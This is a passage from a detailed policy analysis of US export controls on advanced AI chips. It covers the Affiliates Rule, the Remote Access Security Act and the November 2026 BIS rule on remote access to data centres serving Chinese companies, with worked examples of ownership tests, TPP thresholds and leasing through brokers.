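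The other two checks call for written confirmation from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS suggested that sellers visit the site or use independent auditors to verify this. Extra scrutiny should begin when a data centre can supply 10 megawatts to servers with advanced chips. Ten megawatts is enough for about 14,300 H100s at 700 watts each, or fewer once other equipment is included. The 1,200 chips in the example chain draw 0.84 megawatts, so the neocloud would not reach the threshold unless it shared a large building.

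BIS also suggested that cloud providers sign an attestation that they do not give access to advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China. The attestation went well beyond the law because it covered all such training, whatever the model was for. A neocloud that lawfully rented chips to ByteDance for training could not honestly have signed it.

The attestation was only a suggestion, and BIS told companies that its list was not meant to replace methods they already used. The Datasection and Aolani deals, which newspapers reported seven and ten months later, suggest that suppliers did not require the attestation for every sale. Perhaps they thought that a promise to give up legal business was more than BIS could ask for in a guidance document. If so, they had a point, but that meant BIS could not enforce much of what it called good practice.

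The BIS guidance called for the location of the parent company's headquarters but not the names of the people behind that company, almost the reverse of the ownership information Commerce had proposed to collect in 2024. Megaspeed could have answered "Singapore", and its share register would have supported that.

### Adding up listed owners

BIS tried a stricter approach to ownership on 29 September 2025. Until then, the restrictions on a company on the Entity List did not apply to its subsidiaries unless BIS had listed them too, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, usually called the Affiliates Rule, automatically applies the same restrictions to any company that is at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies.

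Suppose two companies on the Entity List own 30 and 25 percent of a Singapore neocloud, and a Singaporean investor owns the other 45 percent. Neither listed company owns half, but BIS adds their stakes and gets 55 percent, so sellers must treat the neocloud as if it were on the list. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025) includes BIS's own example, in which stakes of 35 and 15 percent add up to exactly the 50 percent threshold.

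If the owner with 25 percent sold 6 percentage points to the Singaporean investor, the total would fall to 49 percent and the rule would no longer apply, even though the same people could still run the neocloud. The rule depends on legal ownership and does not cover control through a large minority stake, according to BIS guidance cited in Mondaq's *BIS Expands Entity List and Military End User List Restrictions to Affiliates*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out that such a stake is a red flag, as are shared directors, so the seller still has to investigate.

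BIS took the 50 percent test from the Treasury Department's sanctions office, and the law firm Davis Polk expects BIS to count indirect stakes in the same way. This method can exempt a company in which a listed company has a majority economic share. In one of the firm's examples, a listed company owns 49 percent of company B and 40 percent of company C, and B owns the other 60 percent of C. The listed company's economic share of C is about 70 percent (0.49 × 60 + 40). But its stake in B is just below the threshold, so B's stake in C is not counted. That leaves 40 percent, so the test does not cover C. If the listed company bought another 1 percent of B, B's 60 percent would count in full and the total for C would be 100 percent.

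### Three ways of looking at the same company

The Affiliates Rule and the headquarters test can lead to different results for the same buyer. The table shows how each applies to a neocloud registered and run in Singapore.

| Who owns the neocloud | Affiliates Rule, when in force | Headquarters test for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed Chinese companies, with 30 and 25 percent | Restricted, because the stakes add up to 55 percent | Uncertain, because neither company has a majority |
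| One unlisted Chinese company, with 100 percent | Not restricted | Licence required |
| A Chinese citizen who is not on the list, with 100 percent | Not restricted | No licence required on the basis of nationality alone |
| A Singaporean nominee, holding all the shares for a listed Chinese company | Appears unrestricted until someone finds the listed company | Appears to need no licence until someone finds the parent |

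The headquarters test applies only to advanced chips, but it covers subsidiaries of any Chinese company, whether or not that company is on a US restricted-party list. The Affiliates Rule depends on an owner being listed, but it covers a much wider range of goods. It can also cover a business that two listed companies own jointly, even when neither is clearly the parent.

Neither test deals well with nominees. A lawyer could argue that shares a nominee holds for a listed company still belong to that company in substance, but a seller would first need to know about the arrangement. BIS recognised this difficulty in the rule, citing "opaque ownership structures" as a reason for additional checks when a company has ties to a listed one, according to a passage quoted by Kharon, which sells ownership data.

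BIS did make sellers more responsible for finding out who owned their buyers. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule*, BIS warned exporters that they now had "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership of other parties". If a seller knew that a listed company had a stake in the buyer but did not know how large it was, it had to find out before shipping or apply for a licence. In the example chain, a seller could no longer have accepted "a company in the British Virgin Islands" as a sufficient answer about ownership.

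### Six weeks in force

China responded to the Affiliates Rule and US tariffs with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Tan (2026) in the Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. Rare earths go into the magnets in motors, missiles and many other products, and China makes 93 percent of the world's supply of these magnets. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce in which each suspended its measures.

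BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The rule had been in force for six weeks, and a temporary licence had exempted some shipments throughout, including those to a group of mostly allied countries. Six weeks was probably too little time to learn much about whether sellers could trace owners reliably.

On 5 November 2026 BIS filed a notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), prolonging the suspension until 10 January 2027. The notice gave no policy reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. Beijing matched the move four days later, extending the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations by two months. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on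 16 U.S. entities* (2026), Beijing said this was part of implementing what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks.

As of early December 2026 the rule was still suspended, and it will return in January unless BIS acts again. BIS has put off considering the public comments on it. The history suggests that the US government regards the rule partly as something to trade in negotiations. That may be a reasonable use of it, but companies have little reason to build expensive systems for tracing owners if the duty to do so may be dropped at the next round of talks.

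The suspension probably affected the blacklisting of Megaspeed too. When BIS listed the company in November 2026, it had to name each subsidiary it wanted to restrict, and it named four. Megaspeed reportedly had seven, so three were apparently left out. A seller to one of those three would still need a licence if Megaspeed itself took part in the purchase. The Affiliates Rule would have automatically restricted any subsidiary in which Megaspeed owned at least half.

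Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would extend a listed company's restrictions only to the companies that company owns, not to others with the same owner. BIS listed Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, but apparently not Swiftdata's owner, Tan Yong Pong, so the rule would not restrict another company that he founded.

### The list of remote users in the January 2026 rule

In January 2026, BIS asked about renters directly in its rule on exports of H200-class chips to China. To have an application considered case by case, an exporter had to certify the recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and list remote users who were located, or whose ultimate parent was located, in China or seven other places.

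Because this test refers to parent companies, it is better than one based on location alone. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives could have logged in from anywhere, and their employer would still have belonged on such a list.

It is less clear how well the list would work when chips are rented through a broker. If an exporter lists only the recipient's direct customers, a Singaporean broker with no Chinese parent does not belong on the list, and the three tenants behind it never appear. A useful list has to include the end users, and the exporter can compile one only if every company in the chain passes on their names. The list also describes users at the time of the application, and tenants can change within months.

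A bigger limitation was that BIS required information about remote users as a condition for licences to export chips to China, where Chinese users were to be expected. The requirement was sensible, but it did not affect most sales to neoclouds in Malaysia.

The rule also excluded Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies were most eager to rent. The B200, one of these chips, has a TPP of roughly 39,600, above the rule's limit of 21,000. A Chinese company could now hope for a licence to install H200s in China, but it still had to rent Blackwell chips abroad, which it could do without any US agency asking who it was.

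### The doubt about Chinese subsidiaries abroad

On 31 May 2026, BIS published a page of guidance confirming that a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia, still needed a licence to receive advanced chips. Most people would have thought this settled since 2023, but *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that companies had been asking about it.

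The doubt came from the way BIS had edited its own regulations:

1. In November 2023 the headquarters test took effect as a control on certain end users.
2. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test, for the most powerful category of chips, into a different section, where it became part of a new worldwide licence requirement.
3. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.

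After that announcement, a company could argue that the headquarters test for H100s had been dropped, because the test was part of a requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. The doubt concerned only the most powerful chips, since the test for a weaker category had stayed in its original section.

BIS replied that the headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. This is a fair reading. A careful lawyer might have reached the same conclusion from the January 2026 rule, in which BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, since this suggested that exports to them still needed a licence. But exporters had to infer this from indirect evidence for a year, and anyone who wanted to sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could argue that no licence was needed.

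BIS did not estimate how many chips had gone to such subsidiaries in the meantime. It said that "bona fide" data-centre operators, a term it did not define, could keep using, storing and servicing chips they already had until BIS told them otherwise, provided they otherwise complied with the rules. Without that assurance, operators could have breached General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to use or service goods that they know were supplied illegally.

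The concession let buyers keep using the chips but did not declare past sales legal, and BIS pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations. A seller who had relied on the mistaken reading could therefore face penalties for selling servers that the buyer was free to keep running.

Nor did the guidance affect renting. If anything, by closing off the argument for buying, BIS made renting more attractive.

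### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was meanwhile considering whether to bring chip rental under export law. The House of Representatives had passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024 as part of a larger package, but it stalled in the Senate. On 12 January 2026 the House passed a revised bill by 369 votes to 22. All the votes against came from Republicans, according to *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News.

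The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind BIS's powers. That law lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and the bill would add remote access. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person accessing an item in another place over a network, if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could seriously endanger US national security or foreign policy.

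The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The word "negligent" could matter for a broker that never asks who its tenants are, because BIS might not need to prove that the broker suspected anything. The bill leaves the standard for criminal cases unchanged, so a careless company would be more likely to face a civil penalty than a criminal one.

The bill would let BIS regulate rentals but would not itself ban any. It contains no list of chips, no threshold and no duty to identify customers or their owners. BIS would have to set these in regulations, after informing two congressional committees, which could not veto them. The bill sets no deadline for BIS to act and does not require it to, although Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, told the House that the bill "demands that the administration act".

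### The arguments over the bill

Nobody spoke against the bill in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters mainly argued that the rules should treat renting and buying chips alike. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Amo added that President Trump had withdrawn the Diffusion Rule without replacing it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang later partly agreed with the bill's supporters. Rogelberg reports that he told senators in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, but described remote access as "a feature of the last policy" rather than a loophole.

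Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) that Chinese companies were exploiting the gap on a massive scale, citing the reported Tencent deal in Japan.

Some supporters overstated the legal gap. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by another advocacy group, argues that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign companies train models on American chips through the cloud. Senator McCormick's office (2025) used the same words about the Senate version. According to Tan's more precise account, BIS could already restrict rentals by foreign data centres through conditions on the licences for the chips they imported, but it had few tools for data centres in the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export.

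The remote access rule of November 2026 supports Tan's account, since BIS issued it without the bill and it does not cover American data centres. The case for the bill is therefore strongest for chips that stay in the United States, such as those ByteDance reportedly rents from Oracle. A law that covered data centres both in the United States and abroad would also keep tenants from moving to American ones when rules tighten elsewhere.

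The objections came mostly from industry and from people worried about the side effects. The trade association ITI (2025) warned that legislation restricting access to American cloud computing, among other proposals, could undermine the goal of getting the world to adopt American AI technology. Tan sets out a longer list of arguments:

- China might retaliate, as it did with rare earths after the Affiliates Rule, or speed up work on its own chips.
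- The threat of cutting off cloud access gives Washington leverage, and it can carry out the threat only once.
- Foreign data centres might buy Chinese chips to avoid the cost of checking their customers for the United States.
- American intelligence agencies may learn about Chinese AI developers from the cloud services those developers use.
- Individual rentals may be too small to matter much. INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt an advanced model but were far too few to train a new one.

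The risk of retaliation is the best supported of these arguments, because retaliation had happened only months earlier. The last argument has become much less convincing, because Datasection's main customer wanted a significant portion of 15,000 chips and ByteDance was planning to use about 36,000 at one site. The intelligence argument has some force for American cloud providers, because US surveillance law can compel them to hand over information about foreigners abroad. It is much weaker for a Singapore neocloud whose owners are unknown even to its suppliers.

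The argument about foreign data centres is weaker, at least for now, because Chinese providers have very few domestic AI chips to export, as Tan notes. A Malaysian neocloud that gave up on Nvidia chips in 2026 might have had to wait a long time for any others.

Any rule on renting would also be hard to enforce. BIS already struggles to enforce controls on physical chips, so cloud companies would do most of the checking. Their customers could hide behind shell companies, disguise their internet addresses or split one training run among several data centres. Tan suggests focusing checks on companies with links to the Entity List and on customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power. That would save work, but it would miss a customer who hides its links to the list and splits its rental among several names to stay below the threshold.

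### A narrower version in the Senate

The Senate version, introduced in December 2025, covers fewer users and services than the House bill, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an AI policy institute's comparison of the two texts. The House bill applies to any foreign person. The Senate version applies only to governments, companies and people connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. During the House debate, a cosponsor described the House bill as if it had the same limit, but the text the House passed does not include it.

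The narrower wording might not cover the tenants in the example chain. IAPS summarises the definition as covering companies located or headquartered in those countries and persons "subject to the jurisdiction" of them. It does not appear to mention subsidiaries. The three tenants have a Chinese owner, but if they are registered and run in Singapore, they could argue that they are Singaporean companies. The House version would avoid that argument, but it would also give BIS power over many harmless customers.

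The two versions also differ on which services they cover. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents the machines and runs its own software. It would not apply if a Chinese company uploaded its data to a managed service that trains the model for it. IAPS recommends including such services. The House text seems broad enough to cover finished software as well, which would give BIS clear authority over foreign access to American AI models. Most of the speakers in the House seemed to have a much narrower power in mind.

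Neither version had become law by early December 2026, and both appeared to still be with the Senate Banking Committee. In July lawmakers moved to add three other measures on China and chips to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding a set of chip bills to it (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). It is unclear whether the set included the Remote Access Security Act.

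## November 2026: licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies

While the Remote Access Security Act waited in the Senate, the Trump administration restricted large rentals by regulation. BIS released the remote access rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is an "interim final rule", which an agency can bring into force before taking comments. Agencies often keep this form for emergencies, although BIS had been asking for comments on cloud access since 2023.

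The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits the text of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in its press release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS officials must now interpret a rule they did not write and decide licence applications under it, and some of its wording is unclear.

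### Controlling the chips instead of the lease

In 2009, BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power exports nothing because it ships nothing. The remote access rule mostly keeps that reasoning. It applies to the shipment of the chips, and requires a licence because of how the data centre will use them. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

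This approach let the administration act without a new law. It also explains why the rule leaves out data centres in the United States, where selling chips to an American operator is not an export.

The main control is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company needs a licence for an export, re-export or transfer when all of these are true:

- The goods are advanced AI chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology.
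- They will go to a data centre that gives "direct or indirect" access to its computing power.
- The access is for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. In practice this mostly means Chinese companies.
- The computing power supplied to them is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
- The company making the export or transfer has "knowledge" of this.

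The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the new restrictions to data centres "wherever located", so they cover a neocloud in Germany with a large Chinese tenant. Johnson describes the restrictions more narrowly, as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

The word "indirect" covers computing power supplied through brokers. In the example chain, the Singapore neocloud leases only to a broker, and before November it could have treated the broker as its only customer. Under section 744.24, the computing power that reaches the three tenants through the broker also counts.

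US export rules normally ignore a small enough share of American content in a foreign-made product, an allowance known as *de minimis*. Morrison Foerster explains that this allowance does not apply here, so an American chip stays subject to the export controls even inside a server that another company assembled in Malaysia.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

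12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore supply Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s (11,984,824 TPP) without a licence under this section. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656 TPP, which requires a licence. With eight chips per server, the data centre reaches the threshold at the 95th server. The chips in 95 servers draw about 530 kilowatts.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A B200 scores roughly 39,600, so about 300 are enough, and a data centre passes that number with its fifth 72-chip rack. Five racks cost about $16 million at the price Indosat paid for the ones that served INF Tech.

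In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) says she thinks the threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data centre with Chinese customers. She is right that it is low. In May 2025, BIS guidance suggested extra scrutiny for data centres that could supply 10 megawatts to servers with advanced chips, which is enough for nearly 19 times as many H100s as the threshold.

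One reason for a low figure, though, is that a tenant can split its leases among several sites. Another is that the administration wanted to restrict running models as well as training them, and a company needs far fewer chips to run a finished model than to train one. If the administration had been concerned only with the largest training runs, 12 million TPP would make little sense, because 758 H100s at full 16-bit speed would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the size at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

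A bigger weakness is that TPP measures only speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 1,200 H100s for one week is above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for five years is below it and gets about 150 times as much computing. It is also unclear how to count a customer who has access to 5,000 chips but usually uses 300.

### Linked data centres

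The threshold also applies across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's chips between two linked buildings.

Suppose the neocloud moved half of its 1,200 H100s to a second site. Each site would supply 9.5 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is still 19.0 million and the licence requirement applies. If they really are separate, neither reaches the threshold.

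The threshold is a better obstacle to training models than to running them. For training, two unconnected halves are a poor substitute for a single cluster. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each site can answer different users' requests. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 chips in all, and none of the ten would need a licence under section 744.24.

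### Adding the three tenants together

Each tenant in the example chain leases 400 H100s, or 6.3 million TPP, and together they lease 19.0 million. Whether the neocloud needs a licence depends on whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds the tenants' computing power together, and published descriptions of the rule are inconsistent on this. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country, and in others to computing power for "companies". Morrison Foerster's summary uses the plural, while Wiley Rein's uses the singular.

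There are at least three ways to count:

| Who owns the three tenants | All Chinese customers together | Each corporate group separately | Each tenant separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company | 19.0 million, licence | 19.0 million, licence | 6.3 million each, no licence |
| Three unrelated Chinese companies | 19.0 million, licence | 6.3 million each, no licence | 6.3 million each, no licence |

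The rule probably adds together the computing power leased to the tenants in the example chain. Its threshold is "aggregate", and it covers computing power supplied "to or for" a company, so power leased to three subsidiaries can count as power for their parent. Counting each tenant separately would also defeat the rule's purpose, since any company could gain another full allowance by registering another subsidiary.

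The answer is less certain for three unrelated Chinese companies. The word "aggregate" suggests that they should be added together too. The answer matters a lot to a neocloud with many small Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how the total is calculated among the main points companies should consider commenting on.

### An operator that does not know

If the neocloud knows that all three tenants have Chinese parents but not that they share the same one, the missing information matters only if BIS counts each corporate group separately, because the total under the broader count is already 19.0 million. If the neocloud has traced only one tenant to China, the computing power it knows it is renting to Chinese-owned companies is still below the threshold.

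A neocloud is harder to judge if it asked only about the broker and so traced none of the three tenants. Officials can infer knowledge from wilful avoidance of the facts, and the neocloud's own login records might show all three tenants connecting from one office. If it had such records and never looked at them, its defence would be weak.

An operator that asked about a customer's ownership and received convincing false documents is in a much stronger position than one that did not ask. Section 744.24 requires a licence only if the operator has knowledge that it is serving a Chinese company, even if such a company is using every chip in the data centre. Careful tenants with good nominees can therefore still evade the control, provided nobody notices warning signs.

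Press reports can supply some of the missing knowledge. A server manufacturer might not have known who was behind Datasection's large contracts in Japan until the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it was Tencent. After that report, a manufacturer selling Datasection more Blackwell chips could hardly claim to be unaware that they might be for Tencent.

### New tenants in an old data centre

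Section 744.24 also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre begins to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, the change of use requires a licence. The May 2025 guidance had left open whether taking on a new tenant could count as a transfer when the chips had not moved. It now can, at least above the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security places the duty to obtain a licence on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". That wording fits a single company that owns its building, runs its chips and chooses its tenants. But in the example chain, the host owns the building, the neocloud owns and runs the chips, and the broker picks the tenants. Morrison Foerster notes that a company can be covered even if it took no part in the original sale, but this does not settle who must apply.

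Suppose the broker replaces three Singaporean tenants with the three Chinese-owned ones. The neocloud would see no change, because it still has one lease with the same broker. The broker knows about the change but holds no chips. A sensible neocloud would now use the lease to require the broker to report every new tenant and its parent company.

### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to continue doing so. The licence must be granted by then, so even an operator that applies promptly depends on how fast the government decides. Shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect get separate, conditional relief for 30 days.

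An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is a strange penalty for carrying on without a required licence. It may reflect a legal difficulty, because a data centre that bought its chips lawfully and keeps the same tenants has not shipped or changed anything. A neocloud that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips has to avoid these restrictions, but one with full data halls and a five-year contract might decide to accept them.

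The law firm Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's assertions about earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". If BIS claimed, despite its 2009 opinion, that some of those deployments had been illegal all along, General Prohibition 10 could make it risky for operators to maintain the servers now and for lenders to finance them.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, only four weeks before the licence deadline, so operators should probably plan to comply with the current wording.

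### The exception for recommendation systems

Section 744.24 does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops use to choose which products to display and social media companies use to choose posts and videos. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception is valuable to a company like ByteDance, whose main product depends on recommending videos. Its limits are also hard to enforce. An operator can look up where a tenant's parent company has its headquarters, but it usually cannot see what the tenant's programs do, and the same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day.

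The exception may not help very large clusters much. Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s would have a combined TPP of about 1.43 billion. Even if ByteDance used 99 percent of them for recommendations, the remaining 1 percent would supply about 14 million TPP, still above the threshold. Aolani would then need to know with unusual precision what ByteDance was doing.

### Checking who owns the customer

Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must now carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

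The duty to check covers more than the licence requirement. Whether a licence is needed depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the check also covers individual owners and people who control a company without owning it. If someone living in Beijing owns a Singapore tenant outright, the neocloud should find that out, even though the tenant may not count towards the 12 million. Finding an owner in China is a reason to ask whether the tenant's Singapore headquarters is real.

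BIS's summary of the duty uses the word "any" and sets no minimum percentage, whereas the 2024 identification proposal used 25 percent and the suspended Affiliates Rule uses 50. Read literally, the summary would require a data centre operator to investigate a Shanghai pension fund with a tiny stake in a listed American software company. Operators will presumably concentrate on stakes they think are large enough to matter, but BIS may disagree with that approach.

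The bigger gap is between "customers" and "indirect access". The neocloud's only customer is the broker. To know about indirect access, the neocloud needs the same information about the tenants, which only the broker can easily supply.

### Licences for five countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

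This licence requirement may matter more for the example chain than section 744.24. Shipping the neocloud's 1,200 H100s to Malaysia now requires a licence, whoever the tenants are. BIS can therefore use the licence application to ask who owns the neocloud, without anyone having to find a suspicious tenant first.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided BIS receives the required reports. Stan writes that the exempt companies must report monthly, but Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file the reports. An American neocloud in Malaysia would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it leased 1,200 H100s to Chinese tenants.

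The exclusion makes sense if American companies are easier for the US government to supervise. But it also gives companies a reason to pretend they have an American headquarters. Smugglers have allegedly already used a fake property company in Tampa to buy chips. A shell company with a Florida address and a Malaysian data hall now has something to gain from appearing to be the parent company.

Section 744.24 is the only rule that can require a licence in countries, such as Japan, that are not among the five and where older licence requirements do not apply. If Tencent uses a large part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwells, the amount is probably far above the threshold, and the third party between the two companies would not change that. But sellers can ship chips to Japan without a licence if they do not know of such a customer.

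### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

The remote access rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had refused to enforce since May 2025. The repeal removes the worldwide licence requirement and several exceptions to it, and restores older requirements for particular groups of countries. BIS also restated that Chinese companies need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever the companies are located, which should end the year of doubt about the headquarters test.

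The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The new rule repeals it, which affects renters directly because Chinese engineers who train a very large model in Malaysia no longer need a licence under that control to take the model home. The United States now tries to limit the computing power used to train models and has, for the moment, given up on controlling the trained models themselves.

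BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the licence requirements still cover chips made in Asian factories.

The remote access rule also covers factories that make advanced processors. They must presume that such a processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has reduced the ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which AI chip exports now need a licence. This is aimed at cases like that of Sophgo, which ordered chips from TSMC that ended up with Huawei. It affects renting only indirectly, because Chinese companies with fewer chips of their own will want to rent more.

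### Whether to restrict renting at all

Supporters of restricting rentals argue that a rented chip can do the same computing as an owned one. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the ban on supplying Chinese companies directly. Most of the House of Representatives took that view in January 2026, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang largely conceded the technical point to senators in December. Long leases strengthen the argument, because a Chinese customer that reserves a cluster for five to seven years probably gets most of the chips' useful life.

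ChinaTalk's figures also support this side. Its median estimate is that renting supplied more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies, more than any other source. Stopping all smuggling but leaving rentals alone would therefore miss the largest source.

Opponents reply that renting out chips leaves the United States some control that selling them does not. A company that rents servers in Malaysia has to log in and pay, and the operator can record both, whereas a company with its own servers in Shenzhen can run what it likes without telling anyone. Tan's Carnegie article collects several of the opponents' arguments, and Nvidia has defended overseas clouds by saying that the export rules deliberately allowed them.

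That is true of what operators could watch, but until November 2026 export law gave them little reason to watch. They also usually cannot tell what a model is for. Intelligence agencies may have learned something from cloud services, as Tan suggests, but no public evidence shows how much. The new rule may produce more useful information than the open rental market did, because applicants will have to tell the government about their Chinese customers.

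A better argument is that an operator can close a tenant's account in minutes, whereas nobody can retrieve a server from a data hall in China. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, abandoned a deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia within days of the November announcement. This supports the argument, because no regulation could have had the same effect on chips Moonshot already owned.

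But a government gets this advantage only if it is prepared to restrict rentals at some point, and it cannot take back a model that a tenant has finished training. Tan warns that Washington can use the threat only once. This is less convincing now that BIS reviews applications case by case, because it can approve some rentals and still refuse later ones. Case-by-case review is milder than the presumption of denial that BIS retained in January for Chinese companies' own sites abroad, so a Chinese company still has a better chance of renting chips in Kuala Lumpur than of owning them there.

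### American, Chinese or smuggled chips

Opponents also argue that renting keeps Chinese developers on American technology. The developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, and their rent helps to pay for more of those chips, whereas a ban would send that money to Chinese manufacturers. The US government shares part of this aim. When BIS announced the rule, it repeated its commitment to promoting American technology for legitimate commercial use.

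The argument is weak in the short term because, by ChinaTalk's estimates, replacing all the chips Chinese companies rent would require more than doubling the stock of Chinese-made chips. It is more plausible over five or ten years, since a manufacturer with guaranteed customers can raise money for new factories. But China was already trying to replace American chips before anyone restricted rentals, so the rule would be only partly responsible for any growth in Chinese chip production.

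Smuggling is a more immediate alternative. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, where Nvidia cannot legally sell them. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, a leading Chinese company was using smuggled chips even while it could still rent legally abroad, and losing the legal option would give it a reason to pay more for the illegal one. This seems the strongest practical objection to the rule, because the United States cannot monitor or switch off a smuggled server. It is also a reason to enforce both sets of controls together, which the five-country licence requirement partly does.

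Tenants can also look for chips in Europe. Shortly before the rule, Moonshot was reportedly seeking Nvidia chips from European neoclouds (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It mainly wanted capacity to run its models but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Section 744.24 applies in Europe, so a large lease would need a licence. Several small leases with unconnected operators might not, and capacity for running models is the easiest kind to divide.

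### Early effects on Chinese developers

Moonshot's abandoned Indonesian deal was almost certainly large enough to need a licence. At the late-November Liquid Compute index price of $7.19 per B300 per hour, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, or about 480 for five years. Even 480 chips would supply roughly 19 million TPP if each scored only as high as a B200.

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost overseas computing power entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). But the rule does not cut off access entirely, because it allows small rentals and BIS can approve large ones.

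The forecast also implies that Moonshot depends on foreign data centres more than most Chinese companies do. If computing power were the only constraint, losing half of it would double the wait for a release. By ChinaTalk's median estimate, Chinese companies as a whole would lose a little over a third, so the same work would take them a bit more than one and a half times as long. Both calculations are crude, since staff, data and research ideas also affect release dates.

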